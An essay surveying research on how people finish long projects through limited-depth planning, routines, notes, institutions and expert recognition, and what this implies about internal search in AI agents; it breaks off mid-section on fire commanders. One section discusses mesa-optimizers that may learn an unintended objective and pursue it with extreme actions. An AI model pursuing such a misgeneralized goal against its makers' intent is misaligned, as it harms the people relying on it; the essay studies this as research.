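# How people finish long projects through routines, notes and institutions, and what this suggests about search inside AI

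## Long projects, mental search and the question about AI

A doctoral thesis is an ordinary example of long-horizon work, which means work that takes many dependent steps spread over days, months or years. Students in the United States take a median of 5.7 years to complete a doctorate, according to BestColleges' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Ph.D.?*, which draws on the federal survey of new doctorates for 2023. Yet in planning experiments, people look only a few steps ahead when they work out a sequence of actions in their heads, so something besides mental planning must explain how they finish. Psychologists, historians and organization theorists have proposed several explanations. The question also interests AI researchers, because AI systems now complete fairly long tasks and it is unclear what kind of internal process lets them do so.

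Students do much of the work on a thesis without thinking about the whole project. A student sits down at the same desk at nine and starts writing out of habit, a learned tendency to act without deliberation in response to a familiar setting. A calendar alert reminds the student to renew access to an archive. The renewal is a delayed intention, something a person means to do later and has to remember at the right moment. Notes and a half-finished draft hold what the student worked out last month. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using the body or the environment to reduce the mental work a task needs. The graduate school's annual review is an organizational routine, a repeated pattern of interlocking actions by several people, and it happens whether or not the student has planned for it. The statistical methods in chapter three took other people decades to develop,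 and the student finds them in a textbook.

*What Took Them So Long?* (van de Schoot, Yerkes and colleagues, 2013) describes the Dutch doctoral system, which writes some of this structure into a contract. Most candidates are university employees with funding for three to five years. The contract sets the end date before they start, and they have no influence over it. The government pays the university €90,000 for each successfully defended thesis, so the department also has a reason to want candidates to finish. About three quarters of candidates finish. The paper also lists four warning signs of delay from earlier research: repeatedly changing the topic, avoiding communication with the supervisor, working in isolation, and avoiding submitting work for review. Three of the four involve losing touch with other people, which fits the idea that supervisors and deadlines help candidates finish.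 This is weak evidence, though, since a candidate whose project is already failing has good reason to hide from the supervisor.

### What mental search can cover

Mental search means choosing an action by imagining several possible sequences of actions and comparing where they lead. Lookahead depth is the number of steps ahead a person imagines before choosing. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* illustrates why depth matters with two players, Arthur and Merlin, who move up through rows of disks and collect the points on each disk they step on. Arthur looks one row ahead, so he takes a 64-point disk over a 16-point one, then a 16-point disk, and ends with 80. Merlin looks two rows ahead and sees an 81-point disk beyond the 16-point one Arthur passed up, so he takes the 16, then the 81, and ends with 97.

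The number of possible plans grows very quickly as a person looks further ahead. As Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, K options at each of N steps give K^N possible sequences. Even with only two options per step, ten steps give 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, twenty give about a million and thirty about a billion. Brain recordings that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest that the kind of simulation closest to conscious planning takes roughly 0.8 seconds per step. At that speed, a person would need about 27 minutes to go through all the possibilities for ten steps, 19 days for twenty and 54 years for thirty, even if they simulated steps shared by several sequences only once. The recordings also show faster sequences of brain activity, with as little as 0.04 seconds between steps. A person who could plan at that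 speed throughout could look about four steps further ahead in the same time.

Suppose a thesis involves one real choice a week for four years, again with two options each time. Two hundred such choices give 2^200 sequences, or roughly 1.6 × 10^60. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making in old age* notes that uncertainty adds still more branches, because one action may have several outcomes and each outcome starts its own branch.

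This calculation shows that nobody searches a whole project exhaustively, but it doesn't rule out selective search. People prune, meaning that they drop a branch of possible futures without evaluating it fully, and someone who drops the right branches can look far ahead along the ones that remain. The count is so large because it assumes that the value of each choice depends on all the others. If the two hundred weekly choices were independent, the student could settle them one at a time and would have to look at only 400 options in total.

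People can get around this problem in several ways. They can stop simulating after a few steps and rely on a stored value, a sense from past experience of how good such a position usually is. Kuperwajs and colleagues call a scheme of this kind "plan-until-habit". People can also divide the project into subgoals. Twenty blocks of ten choices leave 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 sequences instead of 10^60, provided that the blocks really are separate. They can act, see what happens and adjust, which spares them from simulating branches that events have already ruled out. External records preserve results so that nobody has to work them out again. People also inherit solutions through cumulative cultural evolution, in which improvements build up over generations until a technology exceeds what one person could invent.

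*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) treats pruning, limited depth and stored values as changes to the search, and subgoals as a change to how the person represents the problem. In both cases, the person still searches mentally, but the search is smaller. Feedback, records and inherited methods move part of the work outside the head, and the dispute about AI is mostly about how much of that work they can take over.

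### Why AI researchers care

Researchers now judge AI agents partly by how long a task they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. AI agents usually work inside an agent harness, which is software that gives an AI model tools, files, notes, task lists and other agents to work with.

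One hypothesis about successful agents is that they use unified internal search, in which one process searches over plans for the whole task and uses the result to steer all the agent's behaviour. The worry about search inside trained models goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network's parameters. It may find a network that only applies well-tuned rules of thumb, or it may find one that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call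 a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

Their main reason for expecting mesa-optimizers is the variety of situations a model has to handle. Training can do the optimizing in advance, or the trained model can do it on the spot. Suppose that training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates, and that the model will meet M kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Finding a model that can do x bits of searching on the spot costs f(x). Training has to spread what is left over all M situations, while the model can put its own search entirely into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets

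(P − f(x)) / M + x

bits in total. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let P be 1,000, and let a model that can do 10 bits of search cost 500. With 10 kinds of situation, rules of thumb get 100 bits each and the searching model gets 50 + 10 = 60, so training should settle on rules of thumb. With 1,000 kinds of situation, rules of thumb get 1 bit each and the searching model gets 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model. It assumes, among other things, that a searcher costs about the same to find however varied the environment is.

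The formula has no term for task length, but their argument about compression makes length relevant. Training tends to favour simple models, and a general method for getting through mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long, complicated maze. The longer the chain of dependent steps, the more space a model saves by storing a method for finding them instead of the steps themselves. So training on long-horizon work may favour models that search, though Hubinger and colleagues put more weight on diverse, branching environments than on length. Nate Soares later tied the worry directly to long tasks in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* and related comments. He argued that a full plan for a messy world is too big to make in advance, so a system that succeeds must keep steering back towards its target. Soares means this as a description of behaviour, and several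 people who replied dispute even that description.

Hubinger and colleagues expect models to learn internal search more easily if they can save and recall information, because storing intermediate results gives them more time to complete a computation. A student's notebook reduces the searching left to do in the head, but a model's stored results might be what allows it to finish a long search. So an agent's notes are not always evidence against search.

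Other pressures work against a model learning to search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a penalty on computing time favours answers worked out beforehand in training. A model may also gain less from learning its own search if programmers build search in explicitly. Few designers of long-task agents currently seem to do this. In *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, search-based methods are the smallest group of planning methods, with nine entries.

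A model that searches could be dangerous if it searches for the wrong thing. Programmers choose the training objective, but they do not directly choose the objective that such a model, called a mesa-optimizer, ends up with. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behavior in training is consistent with having learned to look for either doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently find its way to the wrong thing. A model with a more powerful search and a similar flaw could take extreme actions that its makers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues presented these ideas as hypotheses in their 2019 paper, and they acknowledged that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have a coherent objective.

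*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a small but clear example. It analyses a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Without being programmed to plan, the network had learned to extend possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to prune paths that ran into obstacles. When the researchers repeatedly wiped the parts of its memory that held these paths, the share of puzzles it solved fell by about 58%, while wiping the other parts reduced it by about 10%. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. We cannot learn much about an agent working on a long project from a network trained on ten-by-ten boards.

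### Three claims that need separating

People who bring the human evidence to this question often run three claims together:

1. People look only a few steps ahead.
2. Outside structure carries the rest of the work.
3. An AI could therefore do long-horizon work without unified internal search.

The evidence on how far people plan ahead comes mainly from laboratory tasks and board games. Researchers can't observe a plan directly, so they usually fit models of search to people's choices and see which model predicts them best. *Approximate planning in spatial search* cites several studies in which people limit their planning depth, and others in which chess and four-in-a-row players search deeper as they become more expert. Participants in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* appeared to adjust their depth to the problem. "A few steps" therefore describes fairly well what people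 do in certain tasks, but it is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the brain.

Even if people look only a few steps ahead, outside structure may not account for the rest of how they finish long projects. A student might look four steps ahead, act, and think again the next morning, with little help from anyone. To find out what outside structure contributes, researchers have to add or remove a reminder or checklist and measure the difference, or follow firms and technologies for longer than any one person's plan. Diaries of action slips, which are actions that depart from what the person intended, usually during routine activity, show how much habit can do without conscious supervision. Records of late projects are also relevant. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when similar past projects ran late, which is called the planning fallacy, yet they finish many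 projects whose course they predicted badly. Even when a checklist improves results, much may still depend on the person using it. Some patients with frontal lobe damage fail at open-ended tasks despite having calendars and notes available, which suggests that the person's own abilities matter a good deal.

The claim about AI does not follow from the other two without further premises, and whether those premises hold is disputed. A doctoral student gets structure, such as methods and deadlines, from other people. An AI agent might get it from its users or its harness, or might have to build it itself, which could take the very kind of search that the structure was supposed to replace. Between deadlines, a student who looks four steps ahead each morning, always aiming at the same degree, may have a single steering process that plans only a short way ahead. And even if a way of working is possible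 for an AI, training may not produce it. Mental search takes people time and attention. If a machine can simulate steps with far less effort, training might favour deep search in it. Studies of people can show that a way of working is possible, but to learn how an AI system actually works, researchers have to look inside models, or change an agent's harness and see what it can still do.

Even if the claim about AI is true, it does not rule out mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as mesa-optimizers, with evolution playing the role of training, and humans look only a few steps ahead. A model could likewise search over its next few actions to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and leave the rest of the project to notes and routines.

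## Laboratory experiments on how far ahead people plan

Researchers usually estimate lookahead depth by adjusting a search model until it makes roughly the choices a person made. But a model can fit choices quite well for the wrong reason, since someone who finds a good move may have searched for it or may just have recognised a familiar position. So researchers also check the model against data they didn't fit it to, such as how long people think and where they look. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a more direct approach, process tracing, which makes part of the search observable. For example, an experimenter can hide the payoffs on a map and let participants click to reveal them. The clicks show which future payoffs a person inspected and when they stopped, though having to click may change how people plan.

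### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) taught 46 volunteers to move between six numbered boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, one won 140, and three lost 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. On each trial, participants started in a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, so there were up to 2^8 = 256 possible sequences. On half of the trials, they had to enter their last two to four moves in one go, so they couldn't wait to see the result of one move before choosing the next.

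Suppose a participant starts in box 3 with three moves to make, and the large loss is 70. Two routes matter:

| Route | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 → 6 → 1 → 2 | −70, −20, +140 | +50 |
| 3 → 4 → 2 → 3 | −20, +20, −20 | −20 |

A participant who stops thinking about a route as soon as it reaches a large loss never considers the 140. They compare −70 with −20, take the second route and end up 70 pence worse off than they could have been.

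In Huys and colleagues' model, a participant has one chance of stopping the search after a large loss and another after any other move, and counts whatever lies beyond the stopping point as zero. With invented chances of 50% and 20%, the first route seems to be worth −70 + 0.5 × (−20 + 0.8 × 140) = −24 and the second −20 + 0.8 × (20 − 0.8 × 20) = −16.8, so the participant wrongly picks the second. With a 20% chance of stopping after every move, the first route would seem to be worth +3.6 and the participant would pick it.

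In this small tree, participants in the 70 group took the loss and collected the reward. They tended to go wrong when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, although taking the loss was still worth 70 more. In sequences of four or five moves, people found the best route more often if its large loss came in the first half. Huys and colleagues found no such difference in longer sequences, but they had few cases to compare.

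A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices. The best model predicted 91%. It included the extra stopping after large losses, which showed up in 40 of the 46 participants, and a learned pull towards boxes that had brought high rewards in the past. That pull sometimes led to worse choices. With one move left in box 6, participants went to box 1 about 40% of the time and lost 20, when the other move would have gained them 20. Box 1 led to the 140 reward, but they had no moves left to collect it.

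A dislike of losses probably doesn't fully explain people's choices, because models that allowed for it still fitted better with the extra stopping added. People gave losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains, but matching the effect of stopping early can require a much larger weight. For example, on a route that pays −20, −100 and +140, someone who adds up the whole route would have to feel the loss of 100 as a loss of 240 to rate it as low as someone who stops before counting the final 140.

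In the 140 group, stopping at large losses cost participants nothing, because there was always an equally good route around them. In the other two groups it cost them money, yet they seemed just as prone to it. Huys and colleagues therefore call it a reflex, an automatic reaction to large losses that persists even when it loses money. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, get similar behaviour without a reflex. Their simulated planner keeps searching a route only while the search might change its decision, which becomes unlikely after a large loss. They cite as support the finding that people avoided large losses more when the losses were bigger. But the 2012 model also reproduces this pattern, with the same tendency to stop in all three groups, so I don't think these choices can settle whether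 people prune by reflex or because further search is unlikely to change their decision.

*Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* found the basic effect again. Participants had nine seconds to plan three to five moves and had to remember the payoffs. The best-fitting model was again one in which people were more likely to stop planning further ahead after a loss.

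### Remembered fragments

A follow-up by Huys, Lally and colleagues, *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), used a similar task with three to five moves and large losses of 70. Its participants used two shortcuts alongside pruning, according to *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015). They split a long sequence into shorter fragments, each with its own subgoal, and they stored fragments they had used before instead of working them out again. Most fragments ended with the 140 reward. Participants came to favour different fragments depending on their early experience with the task.

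One of the hardest cases was a five-move trip from box 5. The best route includes the 140 reward twice and three losses of 70, for a total of 70. People most often chose the second-best route, worth 60. The best route starts with a loss of 70, so anyone who prunes at large losses would often drop it after one step. The route people chose also looked better up to the end of its first fragment. In this case, the shortcuts lost them 10 points but spared them a lot of searching.

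When participants had no stored fragment that started from their current box, they tended to move one box along and try again. A person might get through a long project in a similar way, planning only a little at a time. But the 140 reward was an obvious place to divide the task, and Daniel and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether people would divide it so well without an obvious place to do so. Finding the best way to split a task is itself a hard problem. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* formally defines the best set of subgoals as the one that does best on average over all the tasks a person might face in some environment, counting both how good the resulting plans are and how much computing they take. A student writing a first thesis has little idea what that range of tasks is.

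### Four-in-a-row and the effect of practice

A task with at most eight moves can't show how deeply people can search. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues allowed for deeper search by using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one has four in a row. The game has simple rules and about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions.

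Their model of a player gives each position a quick score, based on patterns such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty. It then uses best-first search, always extending the line of play that currently scores best. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and generates three replies for White, which would change Black's score to 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White would pick the reply that leaves Black with 0.3, so the first move's score drops to 0.3 and the model extends the second, which still scores 1.8. The search continues this way until a random stopping rule ends it.

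The model can also miss a winning move, as a person might, because it prunes moves that score well below the best one. Before each search it also randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board, much like a lapse of attention, and this can have the same effect.

In games between 40 people on a 36-square board, the model predicted 41% of the moves it hadn't been fitted to. It did worse without its tree search. With an added rule for stopping early, its search also roughly predicted how long people thought (an average correlation of 0.35). In a separate group of ten, the squares it searched matched the squares players looked at fairly well (0.54). These results make it unlikely that the players were only recognising patterns.

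For most players, the best-fitting depth was between 4 and 6. Depth here is the length of the best line of play the model has found when it stops, including the opponent's replies, so a depth of 6 covers about three of the player's own moves.

The estimated depth of 4 to 6 is higher than earlier studies found, and higher than players' own accounts suggest. van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons to read it loosely. Random noise in the model builds up along each line, so its plans are in effect firm for the next few moves and vaguer after that. The model also stops at random, so it often keeps searching when nothing it finds will change its choice. People seem to be better at knowing when to stop. If the model stops once its choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depth goes down, but the size of the drop depends on a threshold that the researchers couldn't work out from people's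 choices, so the estimate is partly a product of how they built the model.

Changes in estimated planning depth are easier to trust than the absolute estimates. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They also gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player rated 90 points above another should score about 63% against them. The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Players got slightly worse at judging what each pattern was worth, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. Together these changes account for about 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained. People played faster in the later sessions, so the extra depth didn't come from taking more time.

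People outside the laboratory also planned further ahead with practice. The researchers randomly picked 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games each, out of more than 1.2 million who had played a version of the game on their phones. Estimated depth rose by a little under one move between the first twenty games and the last twenty, and again slower play did not explain the increase. These players also overlooked fewer patterns with practice. Unlike the laboratory group, they got better at weighing the patterns too, but they had started out worse at it.

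In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they searched deeper but played no better. According to the model, they may also have overlooked more patterns at 20 seconds, which would have cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper. So lookahead depth alone is not a measure of skill.

Still, the practice result counts against the strong claim that skill replaces search. If players had been replacing search with stored responses, their search depth should have fallen or stayed the same as they improved. Chess researchers have long argued over whether experts search more deeply or recognise more patterns, and here practice seems to have improved both. In a memory test, people who had completed the five sessions reconstructed the patterns that matter in the game better than newcomers did. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these patterns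 more clearly lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

### Why people stop searching

A person who stops after a few steps still has to put some value on what comes later. The pruning model counts it as zero. In the plan-until-habit scheme, people use a stored value instead. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, write the value of an action as

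r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_habit

where k is the number of steps simulated, the r's are the payoffs expected at those steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later payoffs, and Q_habit is the stored value of carrying on from there. With k = 0 the person acts purely on habit, and with a very large k they plan everything.

In an invented example, a student looks two weeks ahead with γ = 0.9. Learning a new statistical method scores −5 in the first week and 0 in the second, but the student has a strong sense that projects with the right method go well, which gives the resulting position a stored value of 30. The total is −5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 19.3. Keeping the old method scores 5 in each week and leads to a position with a stored value of 5, for a total of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55, so the student learns the new method. Without the stored values, the totals would be −5 and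 9.5, and the student would keep the old method. A person who searches only two steps can therefore make a far-sighted choice if past experience has given them good stored values, but will choose less well if that experience is missing or misleading.

To test whether people do this, Keramati and colleagues built a game with two choices in a row, followed by one of four end states, only one of which held a reward at any time. Each choice led to one place 70% of the time and to another the rest of the time. Suppose a player's first choice has its usual result, the second has its rare result, and the player wins. A player who plans both steps should switch to the other first choice next time, because it gives a better chance of reaching that end state again. A player who plans one step and then relies on stored values should repeat the first choice, because it usually leads to the middle state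 that just led to the reward.

Thirty people played about 400 rounds each. Half had two seconds per choice, and the other half had 0.7 seconds. Their choices looked like a mixture of planning both steps and planning one step before falling back on stored values, and the group under more time pressure relied more on stored values. Explaining the first choice did not require pure habit in either group. A planner who looked one step ahead and counted everything after that as zero would have had no basis for the first choice, since no reward came until the end.

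This doesn't fit well with the box task. Huys and colleagues had tried filling in learned values where the search stopped, but this didn't improve their model enough to justify the extra complexity. Perhaps people use stored values only when they can't choose without them, but I wouldn't conclude much from a task with only two real decisions.

Plan-until-habit doesn't specify when to stop planning. Sezener and colleagues propose that a planner should take another step only if what it might learn is worth the time. Suppose one option is worth 10, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. Without looking further, the planner takes the 10. If it looks, it will find the 18 half the time and take the 10 otherwise, for an average of 14. Looking is worth 4, so the planner should do it if the time it takes is worth less than that. If the second option could be worth only 0 or 8, looking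 would never change the choice and would be worth nothing.

On this account, practice should make search shallower, because stored values become more reliable and checking them gains less. In four-in-a-row, however, practice made search deeper. Both could be right about different tasks. In a small, stable task, people keep meeting the same situations and can learn what each is worth. In a game with 10^16 positions, they mostly meet new ones, for which they have few stored values, and practice may help more by making each step of search quicker. Long projects contain both familiar and new situations, so I expect experienced people to search less in some parts and more in others.

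Callaway and colleagues (2022) also treat planning as computation that takes effort. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, they model building a decision tree as a sequence of decisions, work out the best way to make those decisions given the effort each operation takes, and use process tracing to study how people plan. The four-in-a-row researchers cite this work for the claim that people's rules for when to stop planning are close to the best possible. Kuperwajs and colleagues caution that it doesn't specify the process people actually go through. A person could stop at about the right time by following a rough rule, without calculating the value of further thought.

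People can also simplify a problem before they start searching. Ho and colleagues (2022) had people find their way around obstacles on a grid. *A space of goals* describes the experiment as showing that people plan with a simplified mental picture of the task. On Ho and colleagues' theory, a person includes a detail only if it improves the plan enough to justify the extra complexity, so someone crossing the grid can ignore an obstacle in a far corner. Researchers who measure planning depth with a model that searches the full grid may therefore greatly overestimate how much work people did.

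### What a game can't show about a project

In 2026, Kuperwajs and colleagues still list it as an open question whether results from constrained laboratory tasks apply outside the laboratory. Most of these tasks are quick to learn and not very interesting to participants. They also have fixed rules and a known set of moves. A doctoral student has no list of possible moves, so much of the work is thinking of them, and the goal may change along the way. The experiments I have described also provide little evidence about the role of notes or colleagues, because participants worked alone and finished each problem in one sitting.

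People may also do some of their planning when nobody is measuring it. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate possible futures when they receive a reward and during rest, as well as when they make a choice. A thesis takes years, which leaves a lot of time for this kind of planning.

The biggest difficulty is that steps vary in size, so looking only a few steps ahead doesn't mean looking only a few days ahead. In four-in-a-row, a step is one piece on the board. In a thesis it might be one sentence, or it might be "do the fieldwork", and a student who thinks "fieldwork, then analysis, then writing up" has looked three steps ahead and covered several years. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* reports simulations of planners that tended to lose their place in long sequences. Jumping straight from subgoal to subgoal could make the difference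 between reaching the goal and failing. People can also often predict how a large step will turn out without being able to simulate its parts. For example, you may have a good idea of your chances against a chess opponent without foreseeing any of the moves.

It is also unclear how much the benefits of practice carry over to long projects. The players who learned to search deeper played dozens of games, each with a clear result within minutes, whereas a doctoral student usually writes one thesis and waits years to find out whether the early choices were good.

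## What chess players and fire commanders show about expert decisions

Experts draw on years of experience, whereas people in laboratory games usually work with rules they learned an hour earlier. Researchers study experts by asking them to think aloud, testing their memory, interviewing them and analysing records of their games. The main dispute is whether experts decide better because they search further ahead or because they recognise what to do in a situation.

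### De Groot's two experiments

The dispute goes back to de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English edition of a Dutch thesis from 1946. Between 1938 and 1943, de Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. The players included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

For one position, de Groot compared five grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, with five experts, a level below master. The longest sequence of moves each player followed averaged 6.8 half-moves (one move by one side) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Grandmasters mentioned 35 possible moves on average and experts 31. Yet de Groot judged that four of the grandmasters, and none of the experts, chose moves that would almost certainly have won.

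De Groot concluded that depth of calculation could not be the main difference between the two groups, but ten players are too few to establish that. The experts' depths ranged from 3 to 10 half-moves, and with so much variation, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from grandmasters searching about four half-moves deeper to about four shallower. Some grandmasters may also have left a lot unsaid. De Groot noted that Paul Keres said unusually little and that Alekhine gave little more than a summary, and these two had the shallowest recorded searches of the five grandmasters. The experts were also very good players. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) puts them about 600 Elo points above the average player, which could have hidden differences that appear at lower levels of skill.

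A second experiment found a much clearer difference. De Groot showed positions to four players, usually for two to ten seconds, and asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. Over fourteen positions, Euwe and a master each scored 93% of the possible points, an expert 68% and a weaker club player 51%. In one position, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly and the club player placed seven. Euwe recalled that the black king was completely closed in and worked out that the piece on one square must be a knight, so he wasn't remembering every piece separately. There was only one player at each level, and the master was de Groot himself, but later researchers found the same pattern.

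### How recognition could suggest a move

Strong chess players remember real positions well, but probably not because they have better memories in general. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking at a real middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the three correctly placed about 16, 8 and 4 pieces. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

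Chase and Simon proposed that players remember chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that memory stores as single units, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Someone who can hold about five items in mind can remember five separate pieces, or 20 pieces if they form five chunks of four.

To find the chunks, they timed players putting the pieces back. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour or type. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related in these ways only slightly more often than chance would predict. Most of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

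The results only partly fitted the theory. As predicted, the master's chunks were larger than the beginner's, averaging 2.5 pieces against 1.9. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, although the theory predicted the same number for everyone. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger units, or fill gaps by working out where pieces usually stand. Later versions of the theory added larger patterns, called templates, with slots for details that vary.

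Chunks can help a player choose a move if memory links them to moves that often work. Suppose a king stands on its back row behind three unmoved pawns. An experienced player who recognises this pattern may think at once of a rook check along that row, without considering the thirty or so other legal moves. A short search can then show whether the check works.

Memory tests can't show that this happens, because remembering a position is different from choosing a move in it. Chassy and Gobet describe more direct evidence from Bilalić and colleagues, who gave players positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't play. In their own openings, players solved problems about as well as people rated 200 Elo points higher would in unfamiliar ones. The same players did better in openings they knew, so general skill at searching can't explain the gap.

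In *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, Campitelli (2003) gave four players ten seconds to find the first move in each of 49 difficult problems, to leave them almost no time to search. A grandmaster solved 23, an international master (one title lower) 18, an expert 4 and a class B player, who is roughly average among tournament players, 2. When the grandmaster thought aloud in another task, he got through about twelve half-moves a minute, or two in ten seconds. He could probably think faster than he could talk, but he must have relied heavily on recognition.

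### The evidence that experts search more

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that chunking theory overstated the role of recognition and that skill depends mainly on looking ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which Holding tried to disrupt search while leaving recognition intact. Players had to choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, and both conditions affected experts more than novices. If experts relied mainly on recognition, these conditions should have affected them less. But this argument assumes that recognition survives distraction, and counting backwards might also make a player overlook a pattern.

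Other studies suggest that time pressure affects experts less. Campitelli cites one that found no large difference in move quality between games with about six seconds per move and games with more than two minutes. In another, the world champion Garry Kasparov still played at a strong grandmaster's level against several opponents at once, with much less time for each move. These findings are compatible with Holding's if hurrying makes experts play somewhat worse but still far better than weaker players.

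The strongest evidence for search comes from harder positions. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and more widely in complex positions. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli's thesis reports a similar experiment, in which the four players had up to 30 minutes for each of three positions. The average depth of their lines, in half-moves, was:

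| Player | De Groot's position | Endgame | Middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 4.8 | 8.5 | 19.0 |
| International master | 7.3 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| Expert | 4.6 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Class B player | 3.0 | 2.7 | no usable data |

Averaged over the three positions, the grandmaster searched about one and a half times as deep as the expert, but the whole difference comes from the middle game. Campitelli had chosen that position because it needed deep search, and the endgame because it needed wide search. In de Groot's position, the two players searched to almost the same depth, much as de Groot had found. Part of the contrast may come from the instructions, since Campitelli told players that the endgame and the middle game each had a single solution. The table covers only one player at each level, so it can't show how grandmasters in general differ from experts. But the grandmaster searched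 four times as deep in one position as in another, so a study that uses a single position can easily miss what strong players are capable of.

Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a compromise in which better search takes players from novice to expert and better recognition takes them from expert to grandmaster. This would explain why de Groot, who compared only strong players, found so little difference in search. The first half also fits four-in-a-row, where practice made people search deeper. Some studies have even found that grandmasters search less than masters. But in the middle-game result the grandmaster searched much further than the expert, which is hard to reconcile with the second half. Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players in *Expertise in complex decision making* and found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than experts.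 So search probably keeps improving among strong players, at least in speed, even if recognition accounts for more of their progress.

Recognition can also draw on search that other people did earlier. Chassy and Gobet went through 76,562 games from 2008 to find where a player first departed from the published opening moves. From this they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The estimate assumes that players knew every published move they played, though they may have worked some out at the board, and it depends on a guess about how many good alternatives each position offers. Chassy and Gobet call this knowledge "compiled search", because it condenses decades of analysis by many people into moves that a player can learn fairly easily. A master may therefore play the first ten moves well from memory, with almost no searching.

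### Knowing when to calculate

A player with limited time also has to decide which positions to spend it on. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 12 million online games. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by calculating. In each position, Stockfish chose one move after looking a single step ahead and another after looking 15 steps ahead. The researchers used the deeper search to rate both moves and took the difference between the ratings as the benefit of calculating, which was zero if both searches chose the same move.

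Chess players spent longer on positions where extra thought helped more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. Better players therefore seem better at spending time where it helps, a skill that neither their average search depth nor a memory test would show.

The game records don't show what players did with the extra time. They may have looked further ahead, or they may have needed longer to understand a complicated position. Players can't know exactly what a calculation will gain them before they do it, and Russek and colleagues don't suppose that players consciously weigh whether it is worth the time. Players may have learned to recognise signs that a position is critical, such as an exposed king, in which case recognition helps them decide when to search.

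### Fire commanders

Commanders at a fire often have to decide in less than a minute. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 of them, with an average of 23 years' experience, for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986). The commanders described difficult incidents they had handled, and the researchers identified 156 decisions in these accounts. In more than 80% of the decisions, the commander seemed to have recognised the kind of situation and known what to do. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12%.

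Klein developed these findings into the recognition-primed decision model, which works roughly as follows:

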